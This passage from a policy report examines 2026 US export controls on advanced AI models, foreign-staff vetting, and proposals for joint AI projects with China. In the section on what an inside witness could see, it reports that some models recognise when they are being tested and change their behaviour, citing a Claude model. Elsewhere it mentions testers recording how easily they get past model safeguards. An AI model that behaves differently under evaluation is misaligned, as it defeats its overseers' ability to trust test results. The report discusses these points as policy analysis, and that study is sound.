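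That left the broadest theory, that letting a foreigner use the model counts as releasing it to him. This theory is hard to reconcile with what BIS had told companies before. In 2016 it explained that potential access to technology is not a release unless the technology is revealed. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, it said the rules did not cover the use of software over the internet if the customer received no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

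The government's best answer is that enough access to a model might amount to a transfer, because a rival can put a huge number of questions to it and train its own model on the replies. This is called distillation, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing it. *Harvard Law Review* responds with an analogy to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the EAR do not count showing the finished program to a foreigner as a deemed export.

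The critics have the better reading of the regulations, which suggests that the government needed a new rule or law to deal with distillation. Distillation can still do harm, because a company that does it well gets much of a model's ability without access to the weights.

Which foreign staff would need a licence depends on the theory. If the government controlled the weights, a foreign engineer who works directly with them would need one even under the narrowest theory. A foreign lawyer at the same company who only asks the model to summarise contracts would need one only if use counts as export, but the June letter covered both kinds of employee.

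The lawsuit could have tested the point in court, but Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after the customer filed it.

### Precaution and its critics

Officials gave several reasons for the order, and these are not fully consistent. Lutnick's letter warned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. The official who spoke to Axios said that Fable and Mythos had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps in a few weeks. Press reports also mentioned a fear that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026) cautions in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that this account came from a single source and that Anthropic said nobody had raised it with the company.

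In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He said it rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that another part of the Commerce Department did such assessments. The State, Defense and Energy Departments had not reviewed the letter, and Kessler said they didn't have to, because is-informed letters need not go through the process for licences (S&P Global (2026)). He added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the government's voluntary scheme for testing models before release.

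One can reasonably argue that governments should act before they have proof, because they cannot recall a dangerous capability once it has spread, and by the time they have proof it may be too late. There is also some reason to make a restriction worldwide, because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account through a company in another country.

Anthropic replied that there was little to prevent. After it reviewed the Amazon report and tested other models, its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that several weaker models, including competitors' models, could find the same software flaws. Anthropic described the work as routine defence. It had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion, but it published the results and named the models, while the government published no assessment of its own. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of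 cases. It says the Commerce Department's testing centre judged the safeguards extraordinarily strong both before and after this change.

Hoefer describes two standards that a government could apply. It could ask whether a model adds anything to what an adversary can already get, the standard Anthropic's defence relied on. Or it could ask only whether the model has a dangerous ability. The second question is much easier for officials to answer, but it could justify restricting almost any advanced model, because nearly all have some ability that could worry officials. Hoefer found it hard to tell which standard the government was using, because it had decided in private and the facts were disputed.

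Many objections concerned procedure. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that BIS had often sent is-informed letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. A letter that restricted every foreigner everywhere was new. Spencer Fane's lawyers note that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the controls and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

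Anthropic was also in a bitter dispute with the administration over military uses of its models, which led some to suspect that officials had singled it out. The treatment of OpenAI is some evidence against this. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. But Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties rather than a request.

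### A laboratory with foreign staff

The first June letter cut off access for Canadian and Chinese engineers at Anthropic on the same terms, regardless of what the company knew about them, but exempted Chinese engineers with green cards. Under the unenforced 2025 rule, all of them could have worked with the model weights. In seventeen months the government had gone from exempting an AI company's regular foreign employees to barring their access, which it began restoring two weeks later.

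The second letter is more encouraging for employers. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's "foreign national employees" as a group, without listing nationalities or making them apply individually. He said appropriate safeguards were in place but didn't explain publicly what they were. His reasons may have been practical. Rozenshtein had warned that keeping foreign staff away from the models could exclude some of the people best able to fix the problem that worried the government.

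The order also affected employers that use AI but do not develop it. A New York bank that gave its analysts a controlled model could be making a deemed export to every analyst on a work visa. Greenberg Traurig (2026) advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls based on users' nationality. Most businesses have never had to restrict office software by employees' nationality.

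Eighteen days is too short to learn much else. Anthropic's statements don't say how many employees lost access or what work stopped. Anthropic finished the new filter during those weeks, so it could do at least some urgent work under the restrictions, but that doesn't show how it would manage for a year. Rozenshtein's larger concern was that such controls would make it very hard for American AI companies to attract foreign talent. Any such effect would take years to appear, as it did in the studies of Chinese scientists after 2018.

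The case also does not show how BIS would treat an individual Chinese engineer who applied for a licence. The controls ended through negotiation, in less than a third of the time BIS takes on average to process a licence application. The case is not evidence that foreign employees are dangerous, either. The order followed a report about safeguards that any customer might try to get around, and no one publicly accused a foreign employee of anything.

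### Chinese nationals and the Genesis Mission

The argument about staff had started earlier at the national laboratories. The Genesis Mission is a federal programme that uses the laboratories' scientists and machines to speed up American work on AI. On 13 January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton and ten other Republicans told Energy Secretary Chris Wright in a letter that letting Chinese nationals near this work "directly undermines the purpose of Genesis Mission" (Office of Sen. Tom Cotton (2026)). They asked him to bar Chinese nationals from every laboratory's sites, information and technology.

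According to MeriTalk, they also argued that vetting would fail because Chinese nationals were arriving faster than the department could check them, checks might miss ties to the Communist Party, and Beijing could later compel even someone with no such ties to hand over what he had learned.

The department could address the first complaint by hiring more investigators or admitting fewer people. Better questions might help with the second. The argument about coercion is harder to answer. It applies equally to a Chinese engineer at a private AI company, yet the 2025 rule, written by another part of the same government, would have let her work with the most advanced model weights without a licence.

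Treating the laboratories differently from private companies has some justification, because a researcher who joins a weapons laboratory for AI work may come across other sensitive projects. The distinction is weaker for the AI itself, since private companies build the most capable models.

Wright did not adopt the ban. Order 142.3C, which took effect in March, kept individual checks at most laboratories. Cotton was still objecting in late June, the Washington Free Beacon reported.

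### What AI companies are left to decide

The Energy Department's screening does not cover private AI companies, which must decide for themselves how closely to check the people who handle their models. The 2025 rule's test for data-centre staff gave them a standard they could use, based on where a person had worked and what ties the person still had. BIS never enforced the rule, and in November 2026 it abolished the approval scheme that included the test.

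A company that adopted the test would avoid some of the problems of screening by nationality. It could ask every applicant the same questions about past employers and continuing obligations, without asking where anyone was born. But the test would flag a student who had once spent a summer at a blacklisted Chinese university, and it would miss someone whose career raised no concerns but whose family in China was under pressure.

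Companies can also limit the damage from a mistake. The 2025 rule would have required data centres holding controlled weights to use dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave through any connection. If a connection was fast enough to extract the weights within six months, users could have reached the model only through a narrow, closely reviewed interface. These measures protect against careless Americans as well as disloyal foreigners. They would not stop the few engineers who need direct access to the weights, and thorough vetting makes most sense for them, as the July article in Just Security on foreign AI talent argued.

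### The rule of November 2026

BIS announced its next rule on 15 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another embargoed country. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the requirement can also apply to chips already installed if the data centre later takes on such a customer.

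The test is where the customer, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore counts as Chinese. A Canadian company does not become Chinese by employing a Chinese citizen, so it can keep renting computers for her to use.

The same rule deleted the control list's entry for model weights without adding a similar one. It also did not create a general licence requirement for asking an AI model a question, but it weakens one argument that lawyers made in June. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside the EAR. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the new rule as a significant exception to that advice and an apparent expansion of the bureau's authority. BIS had argued for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed Congress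 to grant that power.

A court could uphold the November rule without accepting Lutnick's theory about Fable and Mythos, because the rule attaches conditions to chips that someone has actually exported. The bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027. In the meantime, it can send another AI company a letter like the one Anthropic received.

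## Proposals for joint AI projects that include rivals

American officials used the controls of 2026 to try to keep advanced AI away from China, whereas some researchers have proposed a joint AI project with China as a member. Few designs include China, however. Many projects described as international would admit only America's allies, or only countries that want to depend on neither superpower.

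### One laboratory for the whole world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed the most ambitious design in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. MAGIC would be the only place allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other training runs above a suggested limit of 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold the Commerce Department later chose for its control on model weights.

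The United States and China could launch the consortium together, and any other country could then join. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral site in a country such as Singapore, which has good relations with both.

The staff would work on a network cut off from the internet and in separate compartments, so that each scientist knew only part of the project. They would accept background checks, monitoring of their private lives, secrecy agreements backed by prison terms, and a ban on similar work after they left. *Taking control* (2023), a companion proposal, adds security clearances and proposes recruiting researchers from around the world.

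Hausenloy and colleagues don't explain who would run the background checks, which may be the hardest part. American and Chinese investigators would probably each distrust a scientist cleared by the other country. Under the plan, members would stop selling AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that refused to join or broke the rules, but the plan doesn't cover the export controls that members apply to one another's citizens.

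The proposal acknowledges that openness may conflict with security, so it would have many countries join the ban on outside training but few take part in the most advanced research. A country could belong to MAGIC and share its benefits without having any of its scientists work on the sensitive research. That might suit a small country with no AI industry to give up, but China would be giving up a great deal and would surely want to see what it was getting in return.

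### A vote for China but no key

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, gives China a smaller role. It proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", modelled on the body that the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to run a global satellite communications system. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share sensitive information, and four countries that matter to chipmaking: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later as a non-founding member, and the proposal leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely.

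As a member, China could invest, take a share of the profits, buy advanced chips and vote. Votes would depend on investment. The United States would hold 52%, the other founders would share 15%, and all countries in good standing would share another 10%. Newcomers could buy the remaining 23%, though companies would get no votes. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Together, the founders would have 67% of the votes, just enough to outvote China on everything if they voted together.

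Under Forethought's proposal, one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, would develop the AI. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. Leaders of every founding member could shut down the data centres with a kill switch. If the technology allowed it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Forethought wants these safeguards mainly to stop the United States from seizing the project once the project had built AGI. China would not have a kill switch or hold any part of the weights.

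The draft treaty contains no rules on the nationality or vetting of staff and gives members no right to place their own scientists in the project. Forethought describes the work as unfinished and doesn't plan to pursue it further.

An earlier report, Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), deals more directly with the law. It gives export controls and the ITAR as reasons to keep the membership small, and suggests full technical access for a few founders and limited access for everyone else. Intelsat struggled to get technical information from American military satellite programmes because of the ITAR. A commenter on the report's forum version doubted that even a careful design could stop the technology from spreading, and thought this might be enough to defeat the proposal.

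Intelsat is also a weak precedent for admitting a rival. The United States promoted it partly to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, which launched a competing system in 1971.

### International projects without China

Several other proposals are named after CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes starting with the European Union and its closest neighbours, plus trusted research partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. More countries could join later in lower tiers, which would protect sensitive technology. Swissinfo reports a concern that geopolitics could shut even Switzerland out of European AI projects.

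The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) is for "bridge powers" that want an alternative to American and Chinese AI. A summary of the plan, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, argues that these countries together have most of the world's top researchers.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) rejects a joint American and Chinese AI project as "neither feasible nor desirable". He accepts that CERN, the International Space Station and the ITER fusion reactor include adversaries, but he regards them as scientific projects with little military use, and advanced AI as a strategic asset that spies would be very keen to steal. He prefers a partnership of the United States, its allies and Western companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which a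 country's access to the technology depended partly on what it paid. Agreements with adversaries would come in the last phase.

Belfield is probably right about the risk of theft, but his contrast is too sharp in the case of the space station. Some of the station's hardware was so close to missile technology that arms export rules applied.

### What a witness inside could see or stop

A project limited to allies might spread the cost and restrain Washington, but it would give China no witness inside.

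Hausenloy and colleagues argue that auditing a finished model comes too late, because a system could become dangerous while it is still in training. They want constant oversight and the ability to stop a training run. A Chinese engineer on the training team could see what data went into the model, how it scored during training, and whether her colleagues had quietly extended the run. She could object, refuse to continue, or warn Beijing.

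An outside inspector would see much less. Belfield describes a check in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. If a chip answers late, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about what the chip is computing, which protects the owner's secrets. This check could expose a hidden run, but China couldn't use it to learn whether a declared run is producing something forbidden.

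Testing the finished model would fill part of that gap, but such tests have become less reliable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Casper, Mindermann and colleagues (2026), reports that some models recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. The testing firm Apollo Research found this in one Claude model and concluded that its test results were not reliable evidence of how the model would really behave.

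An insider can't see everything either. A Chinese engineer in Singapore couldn't see a secret data centre in Nevada, so MAGIC's members would still need to check one another's territory. AI companies also increasingly use AI to supervise AI, and Casper and colleagues warn that the people in charge may struggle to understand how that supervision works. A foreign colleague would find it at least as hard to understand.

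MAGIC's security rules would also make it hard for the engineer to reassure Beijing. She would be confined to one compartment and would face prison if she revealed what she had seen, presumably even to her own government. The project would have to let her report something, and Hausenloy and colleagues don't say what.

A government might be able to stop a training run without having anyone inside the project. Belfield describes chips that would start a large run only after several parties approved it with cryptographic keys. He proposes this to deter chip smuggling, but an official in Beijing could use such a key to veto a joint project's next model. Chipmakers would first have to develop the feature. The official would also need to know when to refuse, which requires either good inspections or a trusted person inside the project.

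### What each kind of work gives away

Joint work on AI can mean anything from agreeing on a definition to training a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence). The table lists the types of work roughly in order of how much they reveal, from least to most.

| Joint work | What staff would have to share | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing test methods | Known techniques, definitions and risk thresholds | One country bends the standard to suit its own companies |
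| Checking compliance with an agreement | Chip counts and usage records, perhaps entry to a data centre | Inspectors learn about the hardware and its security |
| Testing a finished model | Access to the model and ways of drawing out its full ability | Testers learn how to improve their own models |
| Safety research | Unpublished methods, models' inner workings and large computers | The results also make models more capable |
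| Training a frontier model | Data, code, weights and knowledge of what failed | The rival can repeat the work at home |

The middle rows of the table could be ordered differently, because someone who tests a model through an ordinary chat window learns less than an inspector who spends a week in the data centre. MAGIC would involve everything in the table, including the last row.

### Where Bucknall and colleagues thought rivals could cooperate

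In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) examined part of this range by grading four areas of research against four risks of working with a rival. Joint work might speed up dangerous AI everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or create an opportunity for sabotage.

| Area | Speeds up AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows sabotage or misuse |
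|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are written rules and good practices, such as a shared definition of an AI incident. They score well because they mostly record what everyone already knows.

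Verification means confirming a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a training run used. The two sides can agree in advance on what they will reveal. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. Their main worry is that one side might hide a flaw in a jointly designed tool and use it to fake compliance. They suggest developing such tools in public and paying people to find flaws.

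Evaluations are riskier because the techniques that draw out a model's best performance in a test can also improve the model. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. Testing whether a model can help with weapons may also require secret knowledge, unlike testing for false or biased answers.

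Infrastructure includes software tools and shared computers. A partner could misuse a shared computer to train a harmful model, but the other partners would be more likely to notice than if it used its own.

Bucknall and colleagues concluded that verification research and protocols were the easier areas for rivals to work on together, but they did not advise governments to avoid the other two areas. They also found precedents for sharing safety technology. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers.

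The grades are informed opinions, and all 22 contributors worked at Western institutions. A Chinese team might worry about different secrets. The study did not measure the benefits of cooperation in each area, and training a frontier model together was not among the options.

The good grade for verification applies only to research on verification methods. A Chinese scientist could help to design a chip-counting tool without entering an American data centre. Somebody would eventually have to go in and use it, though, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspectors could learn about the hardware's weaknesses and the site's security. Their ranking therefore supports designing the checks together, but it leaves open whether either country could safely admit the other's inspectors.

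The proposals say little about vetting. They note that universities may ask researchers to look into a partner's military links and consult sanctions lists and the Commerce Control List, but take no position on whether these checks are enough. They do not address whether a Chinese colleague would need a deemed-export licence.

### Later work and the talks of 2026

Casper and colleagues took up the argument in their 2026 report, which followed a meeting in Singapore that May. They call some safety work an "area of mutual interest" and compare it to Boeing and Airbus sharing safety information. They include certain risk evaluations, which Bucknall and colleagues had considered harder to cooperate on, but make an exception for sensitive intellectual property.

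Bucknall, Mindermann and Yoshua Bengio worked on both documents, so this is not independent support for the ranking. Its contributors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, who could agree on research priorities without showing one another a model.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes expanding cooperation gradually. The United States and China would begin by exchanging information about their systems and studying verification methods, and would later invest in shared research infrastructure with other countries. The plan starts with work that Bucknall and colleagues considered relatively safe and moves towards the area they rated riskiest.

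The United States and China have agreed to much less. In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi decided to start an official dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. After their September summit they added a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits but no joint research.

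Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the US-China talks to extend to technological cooperation, and Trump has made clear that he does not want to share America's lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

*The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), a Korea Times column published before the summit, argued that each country should aim modestly to learn what the other fears from AI and what it is doing about it, without needing trust or a grand bargain. China has proposed something more ambitious, a World AI Cooperation Organization. But a social media account linked to its state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another way to hold China back.

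Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the incident channel would probably require dedicated technical staff, perhaps at the two countries' existing AI safety institutes. Both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. In mid-November the next talks were still pending, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If Triolo is right, the staff could work in their own countries and tell each other what a model had done without revealing how it was made.

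## Whether a joint AI project could employ rivals under these rules

Most proposals for joint AI projects don't explain how Chinese staff would get through American vetting. Suppose a joint project wants an engineer who tests AI models at a state institute in Beijing. She would spend two years testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon or deceiving its supervisors. She has no green card, and she would keep her post in Beijing and report back to it, because the project needs a witness whom the Chinese government believes.

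Her chances depend heavily on who hosts her. No court or agency has decided a case like hers, so several of the answers are inferences from rules written for other purposes. She would also need a visa for any site in the United States.

### The national laboratories

Los Alamos would be the hardest place to host her. The Department of Energy calls the ban on Chinese citizens at the weapons laboratories absolute, so the officials who normally approve visitors cannot admit her. The Energy Secretary can waive the ban, and so can the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration at that agency's own sites. The background review must come before the 30 days' notice to Congress, because the certification must include the review's findings. If the review takes the 45 days the department advises hosts to allow, she could start after about 75 days.

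Two exceptions might help her. The law lets the Secretary admit people for non-proliferation exchanges under a binding agreement, and a treaty on testing AI models for help with biological weapons could plausibly count as such an agreement. The department also exempts remote exchanges of information that directly support its non-proliferation work. A Los Alamos scientist helping with that work could discuss a test with her by video without filing an access request, though export controls would still limit what he could tell her.

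Argonne could take her under Order 142.3C. Work on a frontier model would probably count as restricted, so an under secretary would decide, unless the local field office declined to forward the request. The checks take about 45 days, and the officials who then review the case have no deadline. In urgent cases the department allows a quicker counterintelligence consultation, but for restricted work it does so only after 60 days, and it never does so for anyone the laboratory wants to employ. To use this option, the project would have to bring her in as a visiting researcher.

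The Order's exemption for international collaborations would not cover a model that a private company had trained beforehand, so it would help less than it seems to.

### A private company

Companies build the most capable models, so Beijing would most want her to work at one. Since November 2026 the export control list has had no entry for model weights, and working with a model does not in itself require a licence unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends the company an is-informed letter. BIS's definition of a deemed export also excludes object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs.

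The difficulty is what she may learn from the model. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes how testers ask a model to design a pathogen's genetic sequence and write the matching laboratory instructions. They also hold long conversations with it about weapons and record how easily they got past its safeguards. Unpublished instructions for producing ricin or the 1918 influenza virus count as controlled technology. Even a model trained only on public material can combine that material into something new enough to be controlled.

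A Canadian tester would often need no licence for such work, because Canada belongs to the Australia Group, whose 43 members cooperate to stop the spread of chemical and biological weapons. China is not a member, so the company would have to apply to BIS for a licence naming the Chinese engineer and keep her away from the controlled work for the two months or so that a licence takes. BIS can approve repeated transfers over several years, so the company would not have to apply again for every test.

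If the model described how to turn anthrax into a weapon, the answer could fall under the ITAR and its policy of denial for China. Just Security notes that a company cannot always know in advance which set of rules will apply to an answer. It expects companies to exclude some employees from weapons tests entirely while letting them use the model for other work. The engineer could then test whether the model deceives its supervisors, but a colleague of another nationality would have to run the anthrax tests.

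The company would also have to decide whether it trusted her. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 offers AI companies government help with vetting staff. Just Security suggests that companies adapt the guidelines for security clearances for the most sensitive jobs. Those guidelines count foreign influence and "foreign preference" against an applicant, and someone whose job includes reporting to Beijing has both.

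### A university

If a university intends to publish everything, its own export-control office could let a researcher from a rival country start at once. But she would still need a licence to see any controlled material that a company lent to the project. The safest choice would be to use a model whose weights are already public.

The best open-weight models are Chinese. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that the leading American models are closed, while anyone can download the leading Chinese ones. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights. American government testers judged that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" when it was released. The models that an American university could most easily let her test are therefore ones she could have tested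 in Beijing.

The exemption also works badly for dangerous findings. Her team might discover a reliable way to get biological weapons advice from a model and decide not to publish it. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's published text, results become subject to the EAR once researchers decide to restrict them. If the results also count as controlled technology, her colleagues would need a licence before telling her any more about a discovery she had helped make.

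A researcher's post in Beijing could bar her from a joint project if NASA funds any of the work. Northwestern University's *NASA Compliance Updates* tells staff that a visiting researcher who is also on the faculty of a Chinese university may not work on a NASA-funded project. The White House's proposed grants rule would extend similar limits to other agencies' funding.

### A site in Singapore

At a neutral site she would not need an American visa or the Energy Department's screening, but American export law would still apply to the technology. If someone in Singapore shows controlled American technology to a Chinese citizen, that counts as a re-export to China, according to the text on CustomsMobile. The Bureau of Industry and Security makes an exception if the employer may lawfully hold the technology and American rules would allow its export to the employee's own country. That helps her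 with ordinary technology but not with anything that needs a licence for China. The employer could instead screen her for substantive contacts with China, but she would fail that screening.

The site would also need chips. Under the November 2026 rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, with an exception for certain American-linked companies. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the rule's limit on computing power for Chinese companies at about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, which is small for a frontier project.

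The project would not be a Chinese company, but Holland & Knight explains that the rule also applies when a customer based elsewhere trains a model for a Chinese company or supplies one to it. A project that shared its finished model with companies from all its member states might therefore fall under the rule. Dividing the work among several sites would not avoid this, because BIS counts linked data centres together.

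| Host | Main rule | Who decides | Likely wait | What could stop her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons laboratory | Ban on citizens of covered foreign nations | Energy Secretary or head of the nuclear weapons agency | About 75 days | No waiver |
| Other national laboratory | Order 142.3C | An under secretary, if the work is restricted | 45 days for checks, then no deadline | The field office won't forward the request |
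| Private company | EAR and ITAR | The company, and BIS or the State Department for controlled technology | None, or about two months for a BIS licence | An ITAR refusal or an is-informed letter |
| University | Exemption for fundamental research | The university | None | Secret inputs, withheld results or the terms of a grant |
| Site in Singapore | Re-export and chip rules | BIS and Singapore | About two months for a BIS licence | Refusal of a licence for technology or chips |

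### Planning the project from the White House

The Wolf Amendment could interfere before the project hired anyone. It binds the White House science office as well as NASA, and it applies to that office whatever the subject, though people usually discuss it as a rule about space and Northwestern's guidance mentions only NASA. The office may not spend money planning a bilateral AI project with China unless it goes through the certification procedure.

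The State, Commerce and Energy Departments could plan the same project with their own money. In the Justice Department's view, the president could still send his science adviser to negotiate. Inviting a third country to the first meeting might also avoid the problem, since Northwestern treats work among three or more parties as multilateral and nothing in the law suggests a different test for the White House.

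### Who could change the rules

A treaty between the two governments would not necessarily change American law. The space station agreement requires each member to help the others' nationals enter and live in its territory, but only "subject to its laws and regulations", and Article 19 makes a similar reservation for data. An AI treaty with the same wording would leave in place the ban at Los Alamos and the State Department's policy of denial. To change them, the treaty would have to override them expressly, or Congress would have to pass a statute.

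BIS can write a licence exception without Congress. When it created one for the space station, it explained that the risk of diversion was low and the benefit high. It would be hard to say the same of a frontier model. The station exception is also very narrow, covering hardware that a launch site needs within 45 days, according to eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

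An exception in the same regulation is a better precedent for the engineer. It lets foreign inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons look at controlled equipment in American plants and have it explained to them, and it doesn't exclude Chinese nationals. Inspectors may use what they learn when they work abroad, but the exception doesn't cover taking samples out of the country. By analogy, an AI tester could query a model and read its records but would have no right to take the weights.

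Another part of the regulation already covers American government programmes with foreign governments, if the law authorises them and the president controls them by other means. As worded, it could allow an American agency to share some controlled technology with a Chinese partner under such a programme without a new exception. A company that helped would need a contract and a written authorisation specifying what it could share and with whom. The company could not share items controlled because of chemical or biological weapons, which would rule out the tests for which an exception is most needed.

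An AI project that included China also wouldn't qualify for the easier terms that the regulation gives to organisations such as the European Space Agency, whose members are all governments that the United States classes as cooperating. The United Nations and the World Bank don't qualify either.

Bloomfield and colleagues want new exceptions to the EAR and the ITAR for testing models' biological abilities. OpenAI asked the White House for something similar in October 2025. But Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that such exceptions might cover only people from low-risk countries, which would not help the engineer.

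An Energy Department under secretary could give all the project's staff a broad approval fairly quickly. That approval would not give them access to the weapons laboratories or replace a BIS licence.

| Route | What it could open | Who grants it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Whatever its text expressly overrides | The president and two-thirds of the Senate | The president by withdrawing, or Congress by a later law |
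| Statute | Any of the four regimes | Congress and the president | A later statute |
| Licence exception | Technology under the EAR | BIS | BIS, by a new rule |
| Clause in a spending law | Work that the Wolf Amendment bars | Congress and the president | It lapses unless Congress renews it |
| Broad approval | Restricted work outside the weapons laboratories | An Energy Department under secretary | Presumably the same official |

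The quick routes are also the easiest to reverse. A five-year project would outlast several spending laws and run through at least one presidential election, so China would have good reason to insist on a statute or a treaty.

### Beijing's permission

China would also have to let her leave the country. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, reported that the authorities had begun requiring leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad. Officials decide who needs approval based on people's importance to the country as well as their rank. University researchers and nuclear scientists have faced such limits for years. In September 2026, The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported that some executives' spouses and children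 now also need approval.

Both reports rely on unnamed people, and the responsible ministry did not comment, but China's new border rules are public. According to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), they took effect on 15 September and allow the authorities to stop citizens from leaving if they break technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. Someone who commits a national security crime abroad can be barred from leaving again for six months to three years after returning. The Japanese news agency Kyodo reported that the rules also apply to Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies, though it is not yet clear how strictly officials will enforce them. China's internet regulator says that ordinary travellers have nothing to fear.

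If China joined the project, its government would presumably let some engineers travel, but it would choose them and might keep its best people at home. An American investigator would then be vetting someone whom the Chinese government had selected and whose family might need its permission to leave China. This would be a clear example of the coercion risk that worries some senators.

Under these rules, a Chinese engineer who told her American colleagues too much about Chinese methods might not be able to leave China again. An American placed in a Beijing laboratory would have a similar problem, because explaining controlled technology to his Chinese colleagues would count as an export. Both would be legally safer watching than contributing, which might be acceptable for inspection but would seriously hinder joint research.

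### How far the space station comparison goes

An AI project could copy the space station's practice of sharing interface data while withholding designs. An engineer from a rival country would send questions to the model and study the answers, while the weights stayed on machines she could not reach. Many tests need only this kind of access, and the host could record every question and limit how many she asked.

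The division would be much harder to maintain than it was in orbit. A cosmonaut who photographed every document in a SpaceX office would still need factories, engineers and years of work to build the spacecraft, while someone who copied an AI model's weights would need only computers to run it. Even without the weights, a rival can use the model's answers to train its own model, a method called distillation.

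Thorough testers also want access to more than the public version of a model. According to Just Security, the versions companies use internally are usually more capable and have fewer safeguards. The engineer could not assure Beijing that those versions were safe without seeing them, but if she saw them, a leak would do the host more harm.

The safety provision in Article 19, which can cover even manufacturing data, would also be hard to apply to AI. A model's safety may depend on its training data, on what its developers rewarded and on its weights. China could therefore argue that the provision entitled it to nearly all of this information. But if an AI agreement left the provision out, the engineer might not get the information she needed for her safety check.

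Nor could anyone verify that a government leaving the project had deleted every copy of a file.

The laboratories' exemption for agreed collaborations gives some reason to think a joint AI project could employ rival nationals under these rules. But the Energy Department's examples are all basic science, whose results would give a rival little military advantage.

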